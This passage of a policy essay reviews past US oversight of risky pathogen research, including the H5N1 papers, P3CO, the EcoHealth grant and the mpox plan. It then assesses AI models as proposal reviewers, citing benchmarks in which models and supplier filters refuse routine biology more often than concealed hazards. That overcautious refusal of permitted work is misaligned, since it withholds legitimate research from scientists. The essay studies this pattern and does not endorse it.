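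Kawaoka and Fouchier had both revised their papers and presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February. This time NSABB voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought the altered viruses in Fouchier's paper did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not help anyone misuse the work soon. The minority thought the viruses did appear to be both. This was a question of fact, yet 18 members could not agree on it even though they had the manuscript and could question Fouchier. The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help officials watch for dangerous strains in nature, while the minority warned that surveillance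 was too weak to use them and that the laboratory mutations might distract from more important natural ones.

One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, then complained to NIH that officials had designed the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News, which is published by the centre Osterholm directs, described his leaked letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's advice would affect them. He also said that members heard from nobody involved in frontline control of the disease, and he called the classified security briefing useless. He thought officials cared more about getting the government out of an awkward position than about weighing the risks carefully, though he did not allege a sinister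 motive.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, rejected this, writing that there had been no "right answer" that NIH wanted (660 CityNews, *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies*, 2012). She said NIH had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting, and staff could find no comments from Osterholm (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). She added that officials from the agriculture department and the World Health Organization had represented the people who track and control bird flu, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful (CIDRAP News, 2012).

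Both letters could be largely true. An official can choose speakers in good faith and still end up with a slanted panel, because the people who know most about a technique are usually those who use it. The papers and the data had changed between the two votes, so the reversal alone isn't evidence of pressure. Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, so at least one change of mind had little to do with a stacked agenda.

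It is still unclear whether the majority judged well. No misuse of either paper is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that the decision was sound. The benefits are also disputed. GAO interviewed eight experts about research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and they split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

An AI reviewer would have been most useful before the ferret experiments began, if anyone had been required to submit the plans to it. At the March meeting, it could have given the board a separate opinion on how hard the work was to repeat. But if it had been given only the material NIH chose for the members, its opinion would have reflected any slant in that selection.

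### Four referrals under P3CO

P3CO review began in December 2017 and was supposed to catch experiments like these before anyone paid for them. While it was active, the review group considered four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a web page from the HHS office that coordinated the process. Two were flu projects that NIH had supported since 2013 but whose riskiest parts had lost their money in the funding pause. The group reviewed them in 2018 and found them acceptable with changes. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024. The group found their enhanced-pathogen parts unacceptable as proposed, and NIH did not fund those parts.

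According to an older version of the page, from HHS, the group in the 2019 case found some of the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable with extra safeguards, and NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, then decided to fund safer approaches instead. The two versions may be compatible, since work can be unacceptable "as proposed" and acceptable with safeguards. But in the older version the caution came from the funder rather than the reviewers, which matters for the question of capture.

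Four projects in about seven years is a very small number, while NIH had identified 21 projects with experiments that fell under the 2014 pause, although the pause used a different test. Some people think the low number shows there was little to worry about, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Funding agencies may instead have failed to refer projects that they should have.

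HHS's review group could consider only the research that funding agencies sent it, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Agencies had to send research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, but HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some readers could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain".

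Both readings would let through a project with a 30% chance of producing a pandemic virus, which is surely the kind of project the policy was meant to stop. The 2026 policy's "non-trivial likelihood" at least sets a lower threshold.

Officials disagreed about whether the criteria were clear enough. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that a clearer definition would help, while NIH officials said that the criteria were well defined. Yet NIAID, which had made all the referrals up to September 2022, had its own written guidance telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion". GAO recommended a written standard in 2023, but HHS had not produced one by December 2025.

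GAO's criticism doesn't show that any particular dangerous project escaped review. To find out whether one did, someone independent would have to read a sample of the proposals that NIAID considered but did not refer. An AI reviewer could do much of that reading, but someone would first have to specify how likely a dangerous result must be for a proposal to need referral.

### NIH and the Wuhan grant

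EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how diseases spread from animals to people, won an NIH grant in May 2014 to assess the risk from bat coronaviruses. It gave some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That October, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. People have argued ever since about whether the pause should have covered EcoHealth's work.

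The fullest account of what NIH did is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. In May 2016, NIAID staff read EcoHealth's annual report and asked whether the pause applied to its plans to combine parts of different coronaviruses. EcoHealth replied that the work was highly unlikely to produce anything that could cause disease. It offered to stop and tell NIAID if any hybrid virus grew much better than expected. In July, NIAID accepted the explanation and made a version of the offer a condition of the grant.

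NIAID reassessed the work after P3CO review began and decided in July 2018 that it didn't need referral. NIH later explained to GAO that the bat viruses didn't count as potential pandemic pathogens because they had not been shown to infect humans, and that NIH didn't expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to people.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds. The grant was meant to find out which bat viruses might threaten people, and the rule left those viruses out because nobody had yet shown that they did. According to GAO, studies published in 2013 and 2015 had also suggested that some bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. Infecting cells in a laboratory is much easier than infecting a person, so NIH's statement could still be accurate. But a reviewer who was really erring on the side of inclusion might have sent the proposal up for a second opinion.

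According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the decision argue that the research had not enhanced anything, because the original virus and the modified ones could all infect human cells. Critics say that both the pause and the later P3CO rules should have applied. The inspector general's auditors did not take sides, because they considered the question a scientific one beyond their expertise. Their audit is therefore not proof that NIH funded forbidden research, though some people cite it as such.

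The auditors found that NIH had failed to enforce its own safeguard. From 2018, EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately if a virus showed more than ten times the growth of natural strains. Its report for that year was due in September 2019, and HHS rules required NIH to follow up on a late report within 30 days. NIH did not ask for it until July 2021. When the report arrived that August, NIH concluded that one experiment had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have notified NIAID immediately.

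EcoHealth denied that the virus had shown enhanced growth. It said it had tried to file the report in July 2019 and that the results came from an experiment already described in the previous year's report. Auditors found a July 2019 draft in NIH's online system but no evidence that EcoHealth had finished submitting it. NIH couldn't tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. EcoHealth's account would mean that NIH overlooked results it already had, while NIH's would mean that EcoHealth withheld a result it had promised to report. NIH had also never defined "immediately", and a page from the HHS Office of Inspector General shows that the recommendation to define it is the only one of 15 still open.

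An AI reviewer might have helped in 2016 or 2018 by recommending referral. It could also have compared the two annual reports and identified questions for NIH to ask. It would not have helped with the missing report, which needed only an automatic reminder.

Whether any of this is connected to COVID-19 is a separate question. In December 2024, the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority said a natural origin and an accident both remained plausible. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the disputed experiments were associated with the virus. However the pandemic began, NIH neglected a report for nearly two years. Even a laboratory origin would not show that this grant paid for the work responsible or that a better reviewer would have stopped it.

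### Boston University and the mpox plan

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid they had made from two strains of the COVID-19 virus. In one experiment, the hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it. The original 2020 strain killed all the mice in its group, and the milder omicron strain killed none.

The university said its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. It also said it had no duty to tell NIAID, because NIAID's grants had paid for tools and techniques but not for these experiments. An NIAID official replied that the institute would have wanted to discuss the plan in advance to see whether P3CO review applied.

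The study also fell outside the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses laboratories to handle listed pathogens. According to GAO, CDC added hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the older SARS virus to the list in November 2021, after an official at one institution voluntarily told CDC about planned research. Boston University's hybrid combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus, so the new entry didn't cover it. CDC had kept the COVID-19 virus off the list because the paperwork would have slowed testing and treatment during the pandemic.

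Federal reviewers never had the chance to judge the experiment, and an AI reviewer at NIAID would not have either. An AI reviewer at the university could have given the biosafety committee a second opinion and perhaps suggested calling NIAID.

The mpox dispute began a month earlier, when Bernard Moss, a virologist at NIAID, told *Science* about plans to move genes from a deadlier type of mpox into the milder type that was then spreading around the world. The deadlier type kills up to about 10% of the people it infects, while the milder one is rarely fatal. Critics were alarmed that a government laboratory might make the virus behind a current outbreak more lethal. Supporters of such work can reply that knowing which genes make one type deadlier would help doctors treat it.

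Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated, and in June 2024 their staff reported that NIH's own biosafety committee had approved the experiment in 2015. The staff also accused the department of misleading them about this for more than a year. The department maintained that nobody had ever carried out the experiment, but the Republicans said it had given them no documents to prove it.

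If the department misled Congress, that was a serious failure of candour, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the 2015 review. The clearest problem with that review is that the rules barely applied to the proposal. Mpox wasn't among the 15 agents in the dual-use policy, the funding pause covered only flu, SARS and MERS, and P3CO review did not yet exist. According to GAO, NIH first required its institutional review entity to check in-house proposals for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens in September 2022. The plan became public that same month, though the timing may be a coincidence.

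In three of these cases, the argument is partly about what to compare the new virus with. The Boston hybrid was deadlier to mice than omicron but less deadly than the original strain. An mpox hybrid might be worse than the milder type but no worse than the deadlier one, which already exists in nature. EcoHealth's defenders compared its hybrids with a virus that could already infect human cells. An AI reviewer could predict all of these results correctly and still not know whether any of them counted as an enhancement. The rule has to specify the baseline, as NIH did when it limited how much better EcoHealth's viruses could grow than natural strains.

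### Were the reviewers captured?

Critics often say that reviewers protect the scientists they are supposed to check. Reviewers have had the opportunity to do so, both on university committees and within government. At NIAID, a programme officer responsible for research in the field first decided whether a proposal might need P3CO review, and a committee of NIAID staff and leaders made the next decision. For the mpox plan, NIH employees reviewed the work of another NIH employee.

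GAO expects an overseer to be "structurally distinct and separate" from the people it oversees. GAO criticised P3CO review for its vague referral rule and its secrecy, but not for a lack of independence. That seems generous, because the departmental review group was separate from NIAID but could act only after NIAID had decided to involve it.

Committees that charge for their work have a different conflict of interest, because a client who dislikes the answer can go to another committee. In the best-known test, which concerned medical research, GAO investigators in 2009 invented a company and a surgical gel. One commercial ethics committee approved their fictitious trial after two other committees had rejected it. This shows that an applicant can shop around until a committee agrees, but not that fees were the reason for the approval. One careless committee is also weak evidence about the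 companies that now run biosafety committees.

Evidence of a conflict of interest doesn't show that it influenced a decision. The best evidence of influence would be an instruction or a threat, or a comparison in which reviewers with a stake judged the same proposals more favorably than reviewers without one. None of these cases includes such a comparison. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on this issue, says in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that NIH emails reveal informal vetting and weak oversight of EcoHealth's proposal. Even if that is right, a casual review doesn't necessarily mean that a conflict of interest influenced the reviewers.

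The audit contains some evidence for capture and some against it. NIAID accepted EcoHealth's account of its own work and adopted a safeguard that EcoHealth had suggested. In 2020, staff noticed a possible problem in another EcoHealth application, asked EcoHealth for more information, and then decided against referral without consulting NIAID's committee. On the other hand, NIAID staff raised the question in 2016 without being forced to, and a captured agency might have kept quiet. If the older HHS page is accurate, NIAID was also more cautious than the independent review group about the 2019 flu project.

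Carelessness explains the late report better than favouritism does. For at least five years, NIH also failed to notice that EcoHealth hadn't publicly reported the money it passed to other institutions. The HHS Office of Inspector General has consistently found that agencies do a poor job of checking where such money goes, including on grants that have nothing to do with viruses, so NIH's lapses with EcoHealth are weak evidence of a special relationship.

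The strongest sign of influence in the record is of pressure on NIH from above. On 17 April 2020 President Trump said at a press briefing that the government would end the Wuhan grant "very quickly". A week later NIH terminated it "for convenience", which was not a valid reason under federal rules, and the notice didn't tell EcoHealth that it could appeal. NIH then awarded EcoHealth a new grant of about $3 million to study viruses in Southeast Asia. In July it reinstated the Wuhan grant and suspended it the same day, citing reports of biosafety problems at the Wuhan institute. There may have been good reasons to stop the work in Wuhan, but NIH doesn't seem to have reached the April decision by reviewing them.

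Defenders of the present system argue that the people qualified to judge this research are usually involved in it. Very few people can say how hard it would be to repeat Fouchier's experiment, and most of them do similar work and compete for the same grants. Without them, a board might be frightened by a harmless experiment with an alarming title, or miss a danger that only a practitioner would recognise. Patterson made a version of this argument when she told Osterholm that NSABB's members were experts chosen for their impartial advice.

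This is a good reason to listen to scientists with a stake in the decision, but a much weaker reason to let them vote or choose the other speakers. Osterholm said that NSABB should get its technical advice from disinterested specialists. The government seems to have accepted part of this argument, since ASPR says that a federally funded research centre will run the new national review body to keep it independent. However, researchers and universities will still make the first decision about what that body reviews.

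An AI reviewer wouldn't be competing for grants, but it would still share some of the experts' outlook because it would have learned virology from their papers. It also couldn't have prevented the April 2020 termination, because officials who skipped their own procedures could have skipped the AI reviewer too.

| Case | Main type of failure | Evidence of capture | What an AI reviewer might have changed |
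|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 experiments, before 2011 | Never reviewed: no US policy required a check for misuse | None | An early warning, if someone had shown it the plans |
| NSABB's votes, 2011–12 | Possible misjudgement: members disagreed about the facts | Disputed: experts had a stake, but NIH denied steering | A separate opinion on how easily others could repeat the work |
| P3CO referrals, 2017–24 | Possibly never reviewed: the threshold was vague | Opportunity only: the funder chose what to refer | A check of proposals that the funder did not refer |
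| EcoHealth decisions, 2016 and 2018 | Possible misjudgement: experts still disagree | Mostly opportunity: NIAID relied on the applicant's account | An argument for sending the work to the next level |
| EcoHealth's late report, 2019–21 | Poor monitoring | Weak: carelessness is more likely | Very little, until the report arrived |
| EcoHealth termination, 2020 | Probable political pressure | The strongest in the record, from timing and an invalid reason | Nothing, if officials ignored it |
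| Boston University study, 2022 | Never reviewed by federal agencies | Opportunity only: the university reviewed its own work | A second opinion for the local committee |
| Mpox plan, approved 2015 | Reviewed for biosafety, but outside the main dual-use rules | Opportunity only: NIH reviewed its own employee | A warning that the rules had a gap |

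## Who would control an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer has no career, colleagues or grants to protect, which removes one source of bias. An IRE member has a reason to go easy on an applicant he expects to review his own proposal next spring, and software does not. But an AI reviewer can still serve someone else's interests, because whoever controls it can adjust it to favour the judgments they want.

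### Where someone can steer it

Whoever picks the model has a lot of control over how strict the reviewer will be. In Sharma and colleagues' study, one model's average score was about six times the other's. An official who wanted fewer flags could test several models on last year's proposals, choose the most lenient, and claim to have chosen it for its low price.

Someone also has to write the AI reviewer's instructions. Under the U.S. government policy of July 2026, each agency writes implementation guidance specific to its mission, so two agencies could give the same model different explanations of "non-trivial likelihood".

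A case from the humanities shows how much a prompt's wording matters. In early 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, gave ChatGPT descriptions of 1,162 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, a page by the American Historical Association, one of the groups that sued, quotes his prompt. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, and wanted each answer in under 120 characters. The prompt didn't define DEI, and "at all" set the threshold about as low as possible. The length limit left little room for reasons that anyone could check.

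The government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants. Officials used ChatGPT to label projects as DEI, including an anthology of fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, according to Collins (2026), *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The judge refused to let the government blame the software, which she called "the Government's chosen instrument". She also found that DOGE staff had overridden the endowment's own leaders, according to *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, a summary by the law firm LCW. A more capable model might well have given similar answers to the same question.

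The score at which a proposal is flagged is easier to overlook than the AI reviewer's instructions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agency has an AI reviewer score 1,000 proposals from 0 to 100, and that five of them are dangerous. The agency sends proposals at or above a cutoff to national review.

| Cutoff | Proposals sent to review | Dangerous ones among them | Harmless ones delayed |
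|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 5 | 115 |
| 50 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| 60 | 40 | 2 | 38 |

The cattle proposal scores 55, so it goes to national review if the cutoff is 50 but not if an official raises it to 60. Raising the cutoff lets two more dangerous proposals escape review without anyone rereading a proposal or voting on it. An outsider who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell whether the official had an honest reason, such as halving a backlog, or whether her boss wanted grants to move faster at a favoured university.

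Settings that sound purely technical can have the same effect. Suppose the model flags a certain proposal in 30% of runs, and the agency runs it five times. If one flag is enough, the proposal goes to review 83% of the time. If the agency requires three flags, the figure falls to 16%.

Updates can make the agency's initial testing out of date. A supplier that hosts the model may replace it with a newer version that is stricter or more lenient, and the agency may not notice for months. Running a downloaded copy prevents this, but then the agency's own staff control every setting.

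### Learning from past approvals

Some designs would train the reviewer on earlier decisions, which gives influence to whoever selects those decisions. NIH already has a tool that sorts grant proposals by subject and was trained on abstracts that people had classified, according to HHS's *Grant Application Subject-Matter Classification Tool*. Another person can check a subject label fairly easily, but an approval is much harder to check because it shows only that a committee approved the proposal.

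If a university's files contain 1,000 decisions, 980 of them approvals, a model that approved everything would match the files 98% of the time while passing all 20 proposals that the committee had refused. Developers can give refusals extra weight in training, but 20 examples are very few to learn from. The files also leave out plans that applicants dropped after talking to the biosafety officer. And if the AI reviewer's own approvals go back into the files, the next version will learn from the ones that were too lenient.

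The national record is even smaller. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that the earlier federal panel let almost all of the handful of experiments it saw proceed unmodified, which doesn't fit HHS's own account of the P3CO reviews. Whichever account is right, a model couldn't learn much from four cases.

Training on past decisions could also make an AI reviewer too strict. A model trained on the suspensions of 2025 might learn to stop tuberculosis research without assessing its risks. It would probably be safer to give the model written criteria and use past decisions only to test it, after experts have re-examined them.

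### NIH's term scanner

The closest thing to a working example is a text-analysis tool that NIH uses on its grants. It scans for terms to find research that conflicts with the agency's current priorities, not research that is biologically dangerous.

NIH's *Staff Guidance* (December 2025) requires staff to run the tool on every application they are about to fund and every continuing project, except grants involved in litigation. One of NIH's institutes maintains the tool. If it finds nothing, the award can proceed. If it flags a grant, staff must read the grant themselves, compare it with the director's published priorities, and either clear it or negotiate changes. NIH's electronic grants system then rescans the negotiated grants, and a central team decides whether any flagged grants need more work. If negotiation fails, NIH refuses or ends the award, and the director must approve any termination.

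Officially, then, people decide what happens after a flag. In Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’*, an unnamed NIH programme director said it was unclear who had the final say. Staff had never received the list of terms, so some had pieced one together from grants that ran into trouble. A phrase like "diverse perspectives" had to be justified in writing or replaced with a synonym. An NIH spokesperson said the agency relied on longstanding review processes, but did not answer a question about who makes the final decision.

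In NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*, an HHS spokesman said the tool was meant to uphold "gold-standard scientific rigor". He did not respond when asked who had developed the tool, which terms it would flag or whether it used AI.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms the tool flags comes from its critics. *Putting Cures Out of Reach* (2026), by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, gives a list from NIH employees that includes "gender", "climate change" and "vaccine". 27unihted's *Fact Check, Part 3*, written by current and former NIH staff who oppose the screening, reports that grants were at one time flagged for containing "African American". NIH later removed many such terms, but "Latinx" still caused flags in mid-April 2026. If that account is right, the criteria for reviewing thousands of grants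 changed without any public notice.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, denies that there is a list of banned words. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026* reports that when a programme officer told him staff were being made to remove words, he answered, "That's against my orders". Jeremy Berg, an adviser to the advocacy group, had compared the 2024 and 2025 titles of 777 renewed grants and found that some had lost specific words. Those renewals came before the December guidance, so they are weak evidence about how staff use the tool now. Both sides could be sincere, because a list that only triggers a closer look isn't formally a ban, but researchers will still delete listed words if that is the quickest way to get funded.

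Grants that pass the scan can still be delayed. NOTUS's *'Graveyard for Grants'* reports that an agency flowchart from May 2026 added a review by NIH's central grants office and an HHS counsellor. For continuing projects, it now takes 53 days for 90% of payments to clear this last stage, which most used to clear within three days. HHS says that the central review is longstanding and that no political appointee is involved.

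Much of this doesn't apply to an AI reviewer for dual-use research. A language model can read for meaning, so swapping "diverse" for "various" should affect its judgment much less. Many of the staff who object to the scanner also object to its purpose, and some of them might welcome a well-made screen for dangerous experiments.

The way NIH runs its tool is still relevant to an AI reviewer of dual-use research. Someone out of public view can change what counts as a problem, and the staff who handle the flags can't see the criteria. The NIH example also suggests that human review after a flag offers little protection against capture by whoever appoints the reviewer, because the NIH director approves the terminations and the tool is used to enforce his own priorities.

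### The companies that would supply the reviewer

The companies likely to supply an AI reviewer already have the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as a customer. HHS has made ChatGPT available to all its staff and plans to use AI to speed up grant review. Its 2025 inventory of AI uses includes a pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research at the CDC, a drafting service from xAI and more than 15 uses of software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. One of the Palantir tools looks for grants that conflict with the president's orders on diversity. A company with that much business to lose would find it hard to refuse an official who wanted the reviewer made more lenient or stricter.

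AI companies also sell their models to biologists. The microbiologist may have planned her last experiment with help from the company whose model now reviews it. If the reviewer often stopped work that the company's other products had helped to design, customers might doubt that those products were worth buying. The 2026 policy exempts computational work, but the exemption ends once a proposal includes plans to make a microbe designed on a computer. A company that sells design software would therefore also gain from a reviewer that interpreted such plans leniently.

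Suppliers also have a reason to be too strict, because no company wants its model to have approved an experiment that started an epidemic. The high refusal rates that SecureBio found in some models may partly reflect that fear. It is therefore hard to predict whether a supplier's interests would make its reviewer too strict or too lenient. No company is known to have biased an AI reviewer of dangerous research, but that isn't very reassuring when hardly any such reviewers are in use. An agency could check for favouritism by comparing a reviewer's verdicts on pairs of equally risky proposals, one prepared with the supplier's product and one without.

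### Publishing, testing and locking the settings

Supporters of AI review can fairly reply that an agency can publish, test and lock a numerical cutoff, while an IRE member's bias toward her colleagues isn't written down, and she may not know she has it.

The humanities case supports them to some extent. The groups that sued obtained the exact prompt and a list of keywords that the DOGE employee had used to find what he called the "Craziest Grants". No lawsuit could recover a committee member's thinking so precisely. But the groups sued in May 2025 and the documents came out the following March, long after the grants had been cancelled. NIH hasn't published its scanner's word list, though few things would be easier for an agency to publish, so being able to disclose settings is of little use unless a rule requires it.

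Federal rules already require an agency to test any AI tool it classes as "high-impact" before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train its users and, where appropriate, offer people a human review and an appeal. But the agency itself decides which tools are high-impact, and HHS put only two of its nearly 450 listed uses in that category, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The definition depends on whether the tool's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. A planned tool that would do the "first cut at scoring" on scholarship essays did not qualify. HHS could argue that an AI reviewer that only selects proposals for human review doesn't qualify either, even though no person would read the proposals it screens out.

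The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report ordinary commercial AI products together. An agency that used an off-the-shelf chatbot to sort proposals might never have to list that use separately.

Stronger rules would have to class any AI reviewer of dual-use research as high-impact, so that no agency could avoid them by disputing the classification. They would require the agency to publish the instructions, the cutoff, the exact model version, the number of runs and how their results are combined, and the source of any past decisions used in training. The test proposals should stay secret, because a supplier who had them could tune the model to pass.

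Locking means that nobody may change a setting between scheduled revisions. Before a revision took effect, the agency would run the old and new versions on the same set of proposals and publish how many verdicts changed and in which direction. In the invented example, the public would learn that moving the cutoff from 50 to 60 meant 40 fewer reviews and two more missed hazards. The change might still be justified, but the official would have to explain why. People who overrode the reviewer would also have to record their names and reasons, because otherwise the pressure would shift to them.

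Someone outside the agency would need to keep a copy of the locked version and rerun a sample of cases on it. The 2026 policy lets two White House offices audit the attestation records, but they are badly placed to catch pressure from the president, which probably ended EcoHealth's grant in 2020. GAO would be a better choice because it answers to Congress.

A locked AI reviewer can't adapt to a new kind of hazard until the next revision, so the rules could allow emergency changes. The agency would announce these changes at once, and they would lapse after, say, 60 days unless the outside auditor agreed to keep them.

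## Whether AI reviewers can recognise a dangerous proposal

Even if an agency published and locked every setting of an AI reviewer, the reviewer could still miss dangerous proposals. Nobody seems to have published a study that gave AI models and biosafety committees the same proposals and counted what each missed. The nearest evidence comes mostly from tests of whether models will help with risky biology, which is a different task from reviewing proposals. A model can avoid helping with anything harmful by refusing whatever sounds alarming, but a reviewer has to read the alarming proposal and work out whether it is dangerous.

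### Hazards hidden in ordinary requests

BioSecBench-Refusal, which Wintermute and colleagues released in July 2026, includes 46 tasks with concealed hazards and 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. In one concealed case, a user asks for help producing a protein and attaches its sequence in a file. The request looks ordinary, and only examining the file would reveal that the protein is a toxin. One routine task mentions a toxin openly, but for a medical purpose. It asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom research.

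The researchers tested 16 set-ups, each combining a model with software that lets it open files and use tools. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each appeared in two set-ups. Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each appeared in one. Every set-up attempted every task three times.

Depending on the set-up, the systems refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of those with a concealed hazard. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. This would be a very bad pattern in a reviewer, since it would hold up published research while letting concealed hazards through.

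The two refusal rates rose and fell together across the set-ups, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 is the maximum). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems were reacting to wording, but the correlation alone is weak evidence, because strict systems would refuse more of everything even if they understood the biology. Stronger evidence is that most refusals came from suppliers' safety filters, which can block a request before the model has reasoned about it. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

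The test was also bound to go badly for any system that reacts to particular words, because its writers kept obvious warning terms out of the concealed cases, while the routine tasks are full of them. Most applicants probably don't avoid such terms. The cattle microbiologist says plainly that she will alter the strain, so a model that missed the toxin file might still catch her last experiment. The result is a better guide to how a model would handle an applicant who wanted to avoid attention.

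Some of the routine tasks are also open to objection. Wintermute and colleagues say that refusing one only shows a stricter standard than the journals that published the work applied, and that a test like theirs "has no single correct answer". They report no scores for human reviewers, so nobody knows how many members of a university's IRE would have opened the file.

### When the models only had to judge

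A second part of the study comes closer to what a committee does. The models had to judge whether someone should accept or refuse the task on biosecurity grounds, rather than perform it themselves, and choose their reasons from a fixed list. A refusal of a concealed hazard counted as correct only if at least one of the model's reasons matched one a human reviewer had assigned.

GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they were only asked to do the work. Each set-up made 138 attempts at these tasks. If the percentages cover all the attempts, which fits the arithmetic, correct refusals rose from 18 to between 20 and 27. Each task came up three times, so the gain of two to nine refusals could reflect only a few tasks. Wintermute and colleagues call the estimates preliminary.

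Even at the better figure, four in five hazards go undetected. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks on its own judgment, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. It therefore stopped legitimate work about as often as it caught a concealed hazard, although it may also have refused some hazardous tasks for reasons that didn't match the expected one, which would not have counted as detections.

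These numbers probably understate what the models could do, because a model can't get a case right if the filter blocks it first. Stronger models have also appeared since the study, including Claude Mythos 5.1, which outscored GPT-5.5 on the virology knowledge test and might well have opened the file and recognised the toxin. But the study offers no good evidence that asking a model to adjudicate makes it competent to do so.

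### When the supplier's filter gets there first

Suppliers build filters to stop people from getting dangerous help, but these filters can't easily distinguish a person planning an experiment from a committee reviewing one. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) measured how often such filters block legitimate biology questions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked 33.1% of the questions for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while none were blocked for Gemini 3.5 or OpenAI's o4-mini.

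Improving the reviewer does not reduce the share of harmless proposals that the filter blocks. If the filter blocks a share *P* of harmless proposals, and the reviewer wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the total share blocked or wrongly flagged is *P* + (1 − *P*)*f*. With *P* at 33% and *f* at 5%, this is about 36%. Even with a perfect reviewer, where *f* is zero, a third of harmless proposals would get no verdict. The agency could send every blocked proposal to a person, but it would then be paying for an AI reviewer that cannot review a third of harmless proposals.

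Filters also make it hard to know which part of a system is doing the reviewing. Mahato put two checks behind Claude Opus 4.5, a second AI model and a set of fixed rules about the text. On 104 pairs of questions, each with a harmless version and one that a model should refuse, the complete systems seemed to tell the two apart fairly well, almost entirely because Anthropic's own refusals stopped 92 of the bad versions and 31 of the harmless ones. The fixed rules widened the gap between those refusal rates by about three percentage points, and the second model narrowed it by about eleven. An agency that tested only the whole system would have credited its own reviewer with refusals that came from Anthropic.

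The filter may also change over time. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 questions written by 15 experts, then re-ran four of the models on 2 July, weeks after the first run. Claude Opus 4.8 still refused 95% of the risky questions, but the other three models' refusal rates changed a good deal: Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5 from 67% to 52%, and Grok 4.20 from 80% to 68%. None of Gemini's refusals came from Google's filter in the first run, but almost all of them did in the second. A biosafety office that had built its reviewer on Gemini in May might have found by July that it returned no verdict on many proposals.

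An AI reviewer would therefore need special access. Marshall and colleagues propose that suppliers answer benign questions for anyone, release dual-use knowledge to verified scientists, and open the most dangerous material only to biosecurity specialists who have passed further vetting. A reviewer would need the specialists' level of access, because filters are designed to block the plans it most needs to read.

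The alternative is a downloaded model that runs without a supplier's filter. DeepSeek-V3.1 came last in the same test, refusing only 5.6% of the risky questions. Such a low refusal rate is bad in a public chatbot, but in a reviewer it at least means that the proposal gets read. The test doesn't measure how well DeepSeek-V3.1 would judge the proposal.

### Strictness is not discernment

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. It uses 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set are for the same kind of protein-design work on a harmless human protein, a more worrying target and a plainly dangerous one. Because only the target changes, a model that refuses all three is reacting to something other than the risk.

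The 19 models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Youden's J scores each model by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of dangerous ones it refused. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that refuses both kinds at the same rate scores 0.

| Model | Refused when the target was dangerous | Refused when it was harmless | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
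| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 |
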